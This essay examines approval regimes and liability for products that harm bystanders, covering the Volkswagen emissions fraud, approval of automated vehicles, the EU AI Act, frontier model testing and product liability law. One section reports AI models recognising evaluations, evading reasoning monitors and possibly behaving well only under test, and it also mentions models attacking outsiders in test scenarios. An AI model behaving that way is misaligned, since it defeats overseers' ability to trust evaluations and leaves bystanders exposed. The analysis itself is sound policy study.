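Buyers lost little from the fraud while they were driving. Weaker emissions controls could save them fuel or visits to refill the exhaust-cleaning fluid, and mostly other people breathed the exhaust. Buyers had no way to notice the fraud and little reason to look for it.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating with equipment that fitted in the back of a car. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed laboratory tests. A BMW they tested on the road mostly stayed within the limit.

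California's regulator and the EPA then spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and carried out a recall that fixed little. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The power to withhold approval therefore helped to end a fraud that the approval test had missed.

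Nobody can identify the individual victims, so researchers estimate deaths by modelling where the extra pollution went, how many people breathed it, and how much it raised their risk of dying. Steven Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated 59 early deaths in the United States from about 482,000 cars, with a 95% range of 10 to 150. Guillaume Chossière and colleagues (2017) estimated 1,200 early deaths in Europe from 2.6 million cars sold in Germany. That is about 1.2 deaths per 10,000 cars in the United States and 4.6 in Europe. The higher European rate is plausible because Europe is more densely populated.

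Much of the wider problem of excess diesel emissions involved no such fraud. Susan Anenberg and colleagues (2017) attributed 38,000 early deaths in 2015 across 11 large markets to diesel vehicles that emitted more on the road than their certification limits allowed. Lorries and buses caused most of the excess. Many manufacturers had designed their vehicles for the test conditions, and the vehicles polluted more outside them.

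### What Europe changed

The EU responded by testing emissions on the road. From September 2017 new car models had to pass a test in ordinary traffic with portable instruments on board, and from September 2019 every new car had to belong to a model that had passed. The laboratory limit for diesels remained 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but on the road they could at first emit up to 168 mg (2.1 times the limit), and later up to 114 mg (1.43 times).

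Roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new test than from those approved just before it. Because the laboratory limit did not change, this is better evidence about procedure than any comparison of Europe with America. But the scandal also gave carmakers a strong reason to fear being caught, so the new test may not account for all of the difference. The evidence also shows the value of a realistic test, which a regulator could use before or after sale.

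The 2018 regulation made wider changes. Its preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, refers to recent problems that had "revealed particular weaknesses" in type approval. The regulation introduced the minimum number of market tests and the Commission's own tests. It also forbids makers to design any vehicle system to follow the rules in tests but break them in normal use. Emissions law already banned such designs when Volkswagen used one, so the extra testing is probably the more important reform.

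### Models that recognise the test

AI evaluators now face a similar problem. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future versions will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The results show a clear trend in that direction but don't support a conclusion that strong.

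Tests of the September model, GPT-6 Astra, had already weakened the case for relying on test scores. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in the model that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, as quoted in Transformer. OpenAI added in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, which is the inference an approval authority would need to make.

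Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not show how often it notices. Forkast reports that Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed as many and mentioned them less. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade it "metagaming", and warns that such reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes.

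The comparison with Volkswagen holds in one important respect. An authority that approves a product based on a test learns only how it behaves in that test, and bystanders bear the consequences if it behaves differently in ordinary use.

The comparison with Volkswagen only partly holds. Its engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model may learn to behave well only in tests without anyone programming it to, if training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. A ban on designing products to cheat could miss this, because no one designed the model to cheat. An AI rule would do better to limit the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use, whatever the cause.

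A model that recognises a test may also behave as it would have anyway, or even behave worse, as GPT-6 Astra may have done when it took the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios for fabrications. Regulators therefore can't assume that the test made the model look safer than it is, whereas they knew that Volkswagen's software always made its cars look cleaner.

A regulator could do the equivalent of an on-road test by checking random samples of a product's real work. If one agent task in 1,000 offers a harmful shortcut, as in the earlier example, the regulator would need about 3 million real tasks to see 3,000 such shortcuts. That is too many for people to read, but software could search them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. As with emissions, the rule could allow a higher harm rate in real use than in the test, for example up to twice the test limit. Users would need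 strong privacy protection, and the check would not cover models that people run on their own computers, because developers have no logs of that work.

### Approving a driver made of software

Automated driving is the nearest precedent for approving an AI product. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how authorities approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The maker must analyse the hazards and show how its system deals with them. The authority audits this evidence and the maker's safety management, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. After approval, the maker must keep monitoring the vehicles and report serious occurrences.

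The regulation suggests an acceptable risk of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a maker may justify another measure. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km, or about 560 million miles, roughly twice what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A new maker cannot have such a record before approval, so the authority has to rely on simulation, selected scenarios and the maker's reasoning.

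An overall death rate can also hide harm to bystanders. At a rate of one death per 10 million hours, human drivers might cause ten deaths in 100 million hours, seven inside vehicles and three among pedestrians. A system that caused two deaths inside vehicles and eight among pedestrians over the same period would have the same overall rate. A separate limit on deaths among people outside the vehicle would prevent fewer deaths inside vehicles from offsetting more deaths among pedestrians.

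Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer overall. The "careful and competent" standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but harder to measure, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers.

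International rules are moving toward the European approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules approved a global technical regulation for automated driving and amended about 90 other regulations to deal with driverless vehicles, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and Britain all supported the global regulation, but it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking.

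American rules still set few requirements for how well a car drives itself. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed changing its brake standard so that driverless cars would not need a brake pedal. The cars would still have to stop within the required distance, but the standard does not cover whether they brake at the right moment, which matters most to a pedestrian. NHTSA calls this "an independent question". The same month, it withdrew a proposal for a voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles, noting that companies were unlikely to join and that safety groups considered a voluntary scheme too weak.

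NHTSA therefore acts mostly after crashes. In May 2026, Covington reports, it opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi developer whose cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to vehicles and obstacles ahead. The investigation drew on crash reports that Avride had to file. Acting after crashes can work reasonably well when a crash leaves a record and a software update can fix the cause, but it does not protect the people in the first crashes.

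Software updates complicate approval because the authority approves one version and the public soon encounters another. European vehicle makers must report changes to the details on file, and the authority then decides whether to revise the paperwork, repeat tests or require a new application. UN Regulation No. 156 also requires approval of the maker's process for managing software updates. Britain makes the company behind an authorised vehicle responsible for ensuring that it continues to pass the self-driving test, including after updates.

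A carmaker can often show that a change to the radio won't affect the brakes, but a developer that retrains a language model can't rule out side effects in the same way. The developer could still repeat an automatic test after every update. At the $15,000 assumed earlier for 3,000 agent runs, testing weekly updates would cost $780,000 a year. A large developer could easily pay that, but a small one would need a cheaper test or fewer updates.

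### Who checks under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on sale, but for most of the uses on the high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside inspector. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own quality management, technical documentation and design against the Act. It then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

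An outside assessor is more likely in two cases. A provider of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, needs one unless it follows European standards that cover the requirements. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

These "notified bodies" are often private companies. Under the Commission's draft of the law, they would review documents, run tests and carry out periodic audits. In *The AI Act and Its Impact on Product Safety, Contracts and Liability*, de Graaf and Veldt (2022) examined that draft and doubted that the bodies would have enough AI expertise at first. Under the final Act, as under the draft, a provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But a provider that assesses itself is also the first to judge whether a modification is substantial.

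The provider has to consider harm to rejected applicants, but the applicants play no part in the conformity assessment, and the provider's customer is the employer. General-purpose models, including those behind most agents, don't need a conformity assessment.

### Checks on frontier models

No major developer needs a general safety licence to release a model in the United States, but governments and companies have begun to add checks before release. In June 2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had requested this, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI released the model more widely 13 days later, on 9 July.

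Outside testers can find real faults in the weeks before a release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of whether the model would help with biological misuse. SecureBio got access on 26 October, 22 days before the public release. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused all such requests. The full product, with its filters on, had refused them throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection for people who might never use ChatGPT.

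Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan is meant to protect the public at large, and customers would benefit only as members of the public. But it is aimed at extreme dangers, and would do little for a woman whose neighbour wants to make a fake nude of her, because an image generator can do that without being a frontier model.

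Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could protect bystanders by showing whether a company keeps its promises, if those promises cover bystanders. They are not approval before release, since a developer may release several models between audits.

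Evaluators inside a company can see more than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like employees have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. The same month, METR said that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up, which suggests that such evaluators are willing to criticise the companies that give them access.

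These arrangements give evaluators access and let them speak publicly, but don't give them the power to stop a release. A company that entered into them voluntarily may later decline to renew them. They serve outsiders more than customers, since a customer can judge whether an agent is useful but not whether it might escape from a test. The evaluators and the company still set the agenda, and nobody on either side represents the owners of small websites.

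### The case against approval

The most common objection is delay, which would sometimes harm bystanders. Suppose an authority holds back a robotaxi service for six months, and the service would have driven 20 million miles a month. If it is as safe as Waymo's, the delay leads to between 7 and 38 additional pedestrian injury crashes, depending on which human crash rate is right. But an authority doesn't know in advance whether a new company's cars will resemble Waymo's or the Cruise car that dragged a woman along the road. It could allow a small fleet first and a larger one as evidence accumulates.

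The objection is weaker for many AI products. Delaying an image editor by a month disadvantages its users but not the people in the photographs. But delaying an agent that finds security flaws could harm outsiders if attackers find the flaws first. An authority should ask whether the product replaces something more dangerous to bystanders.

Approval can also protect established companies from competition. If it costs $2 million, a developer with 100 million users pays two cents per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays $200 per user. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026, *AI leaders beg*). That suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer proposes rules for its own industry. The Illinois law partly addresses the objection by covering only large developers.

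Exempting small companies makes sense for dangers that only the most advanced models pose, but it works badly for other harms, because the undressing app that harms the most people may come from a tiny company. A cheap standard test is better than an exemption for those products. An anonymous developer abroad could ignore the test, but app stores and payment companies could refuse products that lack approval.

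The last objection is that regulators are too weak to do the job. They pay less than AI companies, depend on them for information, and may hesitate to block a national champion. European authorities charge carmakers fees for approval, and before the reforms a carmaker could choose a lenient authority with little risk that anyone would check that authority's work. Approval from such a regulator can be worse than none if it leads people to think a product is safe.

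Self-certification also needs a capable regulator, because someone has to find false declarations and force recalls. If the regulator is slow, prior approval delays the developer, whereas self-certification leaves bystanders exposed. The West Virginia researchers caught what authorities on two continents had missed, and the EU now requires carmakers to give qualified third parties the data they need to repeat official tests. AI law could require developers to do the same for researchers who want to check an approved model.

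## What can an injured bystander claim today?

A pedestrian injured by a defective machine can usually sue its maker in both the United States and the European Union. Bystanders who lose reputation, privacy or income have much weaker claims, and AI software often causes such losses.

### How strangers gained the right to sue

For most of the nineteenth century, an American hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that sold it to them. A maker that sold through dealers had no contract with the final customer, let alone with a passer-by. Courts made exceptions mainly for obviously dangerous products such as mislabelled poison.

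Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out of it when a wheel made of defective wood crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it properly. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that a maker owes a duty of care, even without a contract, if careless manufacture would make the product dangerous to life and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it.

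The law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, writes that after *MacPherson v. Buick* even an injured pedestrian could sue the carmaker. The law that grew out of the ruling does allow this, but MacPherson owned the car, and Cardozo's rule referred to people who use the product. The rule also required negligence, so a pedestrian would have had to find out what went wrong in the factory and show that a careful company would have prevented it.

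California's Supreme Court removed that burden for bystanders in 1969. Sandra Elmore was driving a Rambler station wagon with fewer than 2,800 miles on it when a metal part, probably the drive shaft, came loose and dug into the road. The car swerved into the opposite lane and hit Anna May Waters's car. The trial judge dismissed both women's claims before the jury could consider them. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (Peters, 1969) and held that strict liability for defective products also protects bystanders.

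His reasoning resembles the externality argument. Buyers can inspect a product and choose a reputable brand, but bystanders can usually do neither, so they "should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user". The ruling covers reasonably foreseeable injuries to bystanders and lets the victim sue the retailer as well as the maker. Courts in other states followed, including Arizona's in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

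### Is AI software a defective product?

American product liability is mostly state law, so two courts can decide similar facts differently. It also applies only to products, which courts have traditionally understood as physical things. In 2017 a New Jersey court released a man from custody after consulting the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores the risk of releasing a defendant. Christian Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the tool, alleging that the man murdered her son three days after the release. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled against her in *Rodgers v. Christie*, because the tool, which supplied information and recommendations, was neither a physical object nor much like one.

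A federal judge in Florida took a different view in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned the suicide of a teenager who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 she allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, though not claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause grave harm on a massive scale, regardless of whether it is tangible. This test would cover the largest chatbots but might exclude an undressing app with a few thousand users, even though the app can gravely harm each victim.

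The victim also has to prove that the product was defective. A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so claims about AI usually concern the design or the warnings. Most courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and some require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design.

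Injured bystanders and their families can win claims against the maker of an AI product. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction while the driver was reaching for his phone. The Tesla hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car. Her family and her injured companion argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a jury found the design defective and the warnings inadequate, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

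Restricting a car feature to certain roads is easy to explain to a jury. Someone harmed by a language model might instead compare it with other models. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, some models attacked outsiders far more often than others, which suggests a safer design is possible. The developer could reply that the safer models came later, or that they were worse at the work customers wanted.

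### Foreseeable harm and the user's part in it

Courts disagree about how far a maker must anticipate what users will do to strangers. Snapchat used to offer a filter that showed the user's speed on a photo. A driver in Georgia was allegedly using it at more than 100 miles per hour when she hit Wentworth Maynard's car and left him with severe brain damage. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that makers must take reasonable care to design against foreseeable risks, including risks from misuse. It did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

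A driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The family sued Apple, which had patented a way to lock a driver's phone but had not used it. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeals court ruled that Apple owed the family no duty of care, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

AI developers may find it harder than Apple did to deny that they foresaw a danger. Several publish test results describing how their models deceive people or attack outsiders. Those reports help victims prove that a harm was foreseeable, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to want less testing or less publication.

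Even a foreseeable harm may legally be the user's fault alone, though a user's carelessness seldom excuses the maker completely. In the Tesla case, the jury assigned the driver 67% of the blame and still made the company pay for the rest. A deliberate crime by the user is more likely to end the maker's responsibility, so Suzanne Adams's estate has to show that her son's violence was a foreseeable result of how ChatGPT behaved. That is much harder than showing that a distracted driver might hit someone.

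Other companies may also alter a product after it leaves its maker. Sharkey cites a 2019 Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, which held that turbine makers could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are retraining it to make sexual images of children. But the turbine ruling applied maritime law and concerned equipment that needed the dangerous part to work. An image generator does not need abusive training data, so a court could easily distinguish the two cases.

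### Financial loss, Section 230 and free speech

In negligence and product liability cases, American courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. When a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 forced thousands of people from their homes, local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover the lost income from the gas company in negligence. The court feared liability without a clear limit, since each business's loss also affects its suppliers and employees. The same worry would arise if an AI agent took down a payment service that thousands of shops relied on.

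Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Clementa Pinckney died in the 2015 shooting at a Charleston church, and his daughter sued Facebook's owner, Meta, alleging that its algorithms had helped radicalise the killer. In February 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred her state-law claims, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

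That protection should be weaker for generative AI, because the model composes the text or picture itself. The false accusation against the radio host Mark Walters, for example, came from the model alone. When a user uploads a photograph and asks for an alteration, a company could still argue that its system only reworks what the user supplied. But if the system alters the photograph to make the person appear undressed, the system adds the harmful part.

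Developers also invoke constitutional free speech protections. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's replies were speech that its users had a right to receive. The judge in *Garcia* said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the replies were speech, and the parties settled before the court resolved the question.

Free speech law makes defamation claims harder too. Walters lost in May 2025 on several grounds. The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence, damage, or the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove. Relying on warnings is troubling for bystanders because the person whose reputation is at stake never sees the warning and cannot make anyone heed it.

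### What changes in Europe on 9 December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected from "after 9 December", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a substantially modified product counts as new. An update that gives an old chatbot new functions and new hazards could therefore bring it under the directive.

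Any natural person who suffers a covered harm can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product, but companies cannot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). Free and open-source software is exempt when nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

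The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. Suppose a faulty agent wrecks a freelance designer's laptop, which she uses for both work and family. She can claim for the laptop and for any family photographs she has not backed up, but not for her clients' files.

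Under the directive, no one can claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself therefore cannot claim for the violation of her privacy. If the picture causes a diagnosable depression, she may be able to claim for the illness, but she still has to prove that the image generator was defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to present a safer design. If a manufacturer designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble. The manufacturer is just as liable to the victim when a third party contributes to the harm, for example by hacking a vulnerable product.

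The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two sets of rules make this easier. Under the first, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an AI product, that could include test results, logs and records of earlier incidents. This duty applies only to a defendant in a case that has already begun, so it does little to help someone who does not know whose agent caused the harm.

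Under the second, the court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

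A further presumption applies in technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The victim then only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. For example, if a robot's logs recorded several earlier failures to recognise people in wheelchairs, a court could presume that a defect caused the robot's latest collision with a wheelchair user, even if nobody could identify which part of the model was responsible.

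The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It also escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers may rely on this defence often, since much about how models behave is still unknown. But a developer that skipped an available test could not use it for a defect the test would have revealed. Finland excludes the defence altogether, according to Reed Smith.

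A directive takes full effect only when each member state writes it into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. That brings the total to at least four of 27. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, after the deadline, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

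If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. After the deadline, national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that will not always be enough to give victims the rights it provides.

### Three bystanders

The following invented cases show how much depends on the type of loss:

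- A delivery robot drives into a woman standing on the pavement. She loses 40,000 in medical costs and wages.
- An employer asks a chatbot about a job applicant, and it wrongly answers that he has a conviction for fraud. The employer withdraws the offer, which costs him 50,000 in pay.
- An agent collecting prices overloads a company's server. The hardware survives, but the company spends 20,000 on restoring the service and loses 80,000 in sales.

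| Bystander | United States | EU directive | Other European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Recovers if she proves a defect | Recovers, probably with easier proof | Possible claim against a careless operator |
| Man falsely called a criminal | May recover for defamation | No claim for the lost job | Possible defamation or data protection claim |
| Company with the disabled server | Probably recovers little or nothing from the developer | No claim | Depends on national law |

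The pedestrian has the best case in both systems. In the United States, the robot is a physical product, her injury is foreseeable, and neither Section 230 nor free speech is at issue. She still needs evidence of a defect, which may require an expensive expert and a legal dispute over the robot's logs. In Europe, a court might treat the robot hitting someone who was standing still on a pavement as an obvious malfunction, in which case it could presume the defect. She can claim for pain and suffering in both places, though in Europe the amount depends on national law.

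The job applicant has a stronger defamation case than Walters had, because the employer believed the chatbot and the applicant lost money as a result. As a private person, he usually has to show only negligence. The AI company would still point to its warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. His lawyers could answer that the employer took the answer seriously despite the warning, but the outcome is uncertain.

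The directive does not help him, because his loss is purely financial. Even if the accusation made him ill, he would face another obstacle, because the directive counts software, but not information, as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old law that a column with harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a false answer is also just information, and the victim could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

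Other European laws may help him more. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people claim compensation for breaches, and the directive does not affect those claims. National courts can also order a company to stop repeating a falsehood, as a Hamburg court did in September 2025 after xAI's Grok made a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

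The company with the disabled server has the weakest claim. Its lost sales are a purely financial loss, so an American negligence claim would probably fail. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows compensation for the cost of restoring a system and for revenue lost during an outage, but it is aimed at people who deliberately enter or damage computers without permission, and it expressly bars claims for negligently designed software. The company might win against a deployer who knowingly sent an agent into a system without permission, but it would probably lose against a developer whose agent made a mistake.

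The company cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. If the same agent deleted a neighbour's family photographs, the neighbour could claim the cost of recovering them, although the fault was identical and the company's loss much larger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

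### Firearms, where Congress protected the makers

Legislators can also take claims away from bystanders. In 2005, after cities and shooting victims had repeatedly sued the gun industry, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers for harm resulting from someone else's criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun.

The Act has exceptions. A victim can sue over a design defect, for example, if a gun goes off when someone drops it. But if someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the sole cause of the injury, so the victim cannot argue that a safer design, such as a lock that recognises the owner, would have prevented it. A victim can also sue when a company knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the violation helps to cause the harm. Families of Sandy Hook school shooting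 victims relied on this exception in a case about Remington's advertising, which the company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

Mexico tried to use the same exception. It accused Smith & Wesson and other American gun companies of aiding illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*. The Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies took part in the dealers' crimes, and that knowing some dealers break the law was not enough.

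The Act reverses the reasoning in *Elmore*. A bystander who is shot could not inspect the gun or choose its maker, but has fewer rights against that maker than an owner whose gun explodes. The shooter remains liable but is often dead, in prison or unable to pay. A similar law for AI would leave a woman depicted in a fake nude with a claim only against the user, whom she may never identify. By contrast, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some American politicians to make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for misuse.

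## Should AI developers be strictly liable to non-users?

There is a good case for making a developer pay when an AI system it hosts harms a bystander by doing something that would be wrong for a human to do, even if the developer was careful. The case is weaker when the developer releases the model for anyone to download, because it cannot monitor or correct the copies. Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have proposed such rules. Their bills would still leave many bystanders without compensation, and one of the bills could take away claims that victims have now.

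### What negligence leaves unpaid

In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), which addresses a Rhode Island proposal, the law professor argues that courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to people on foot or whether the driver needed such a heavy vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether a developer skipped some established safety technique but not whether it should have released the system at all.

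In the earlier example of a product that sells for 1,000, each unit from a careful maker still causes bystanders 20 of expected injury. A buyer who values the product at 1,040 gains 10 by buying it for 1,030, while bystanders lose 20. Strict liability would raise the price to 1,050, so this buyer would decline and society would be 10 better off.

Negligence also gives developers little reason to invent new precautions. A developer that uses every accepted technique has met its legal duty, even if the techniques work badly. Weil thinks this is a serious weakness because leading experts expect that powerful future systems will need major technical breakthroughs before they are safe to deploy. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes would profit from finding a better technique.

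Weil doubts that product liability fills the gap, since courts judge a product's design much as they judge whether a person took reasonable care. Weil also says that product liability does not cover AI systems offered free or as a service. That claim is too broad after the *Garcia* ruling, which let product liability claims against a chatbot app proceed.

Compensatory damages cannot deter a developer from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil calls such risks uninsurable and proposes that courts charge developers for them in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse.

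Suppose a weakness in a system creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $10 million. The same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident. If a court adds $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected extra payment is also $10 million, so it has the right incentive before anything happens.

Nobody can measure the chance of the disaster, which makes it difficult to set the right punitive award. The award should be $100 million if the chance were 1 in a million, and $10 billion if it were 1 in 10,000. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident cost its victims $5 million, the punitive award would probably have to be less than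 $50 million.

### When the user cannot pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) analyses a different gap, in which the user is responsible for the harm but too poor to pay for it. It covers both accidents, such as a lawnmower throwing a stone into a neighbour's eye, and gun crimes.

Hay and Spier find that if users can pay in full for the harm they cause, the law should hold them liable and not the maker. Users will then be careful, and they will pay extra for a safer product because it reduces what they expect to owe. If users cannot pay in full, they should pay what they can and the maker should pay the rest, a rule Hay and Spier call "residual-manufacturer liability".

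Suppose a program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a stranger a loss of 1,000,000, and the user can pay only 20,000 in damages. The expected loss is 100, of which the user bears 2. A safeguard costing 30 would cut the risk by four fifths, but users would not pay for it because it would save each of them only 1.60.

Under residual liability, the maker owes the remaining 980,000. To cover its costs and its expected payments to victims, it has to charge 1,098 without the safeguard but only 1,049.60 with it. A maker that leaves the safeguard out will therefore lose its customers to one that includes it.

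The rule does less to make users careful. If a user could halve the remaining risk with 5 worth of effort, doing so would prevent 10 of expected harm but save the user only 0.20, so the user would probably not bother. Holding the maker liable for the whole million would weaken the user's incentive further, because the user would then owe nothing.

Hay and Spier assume that makers compete, that buyers can see how safe a product is, that makers can pay any claim, and that going to court costs nothing. They show that the rule can backfire when some users are much more dangerous than others. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential customers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01.

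If the maker has to pay for harm to bystanders and cannot tell harmless customers from harmful ones, it must charge at least $13 to break even. The harmless customers then stop buying, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful customers remain. For every 100 potential customers, the total benefit to society falls from about $296 to one cent.

A developer that hosts its own model can partly avoid this problem, because it can see what its customers do and refuse to serve the dangerous ones or charge them more. Hay and Spier assumed that makers cannot control a product after the sale. That is true of guns and downloaded models, but much less true of a chatbot or agent that runs on its developer's computers.

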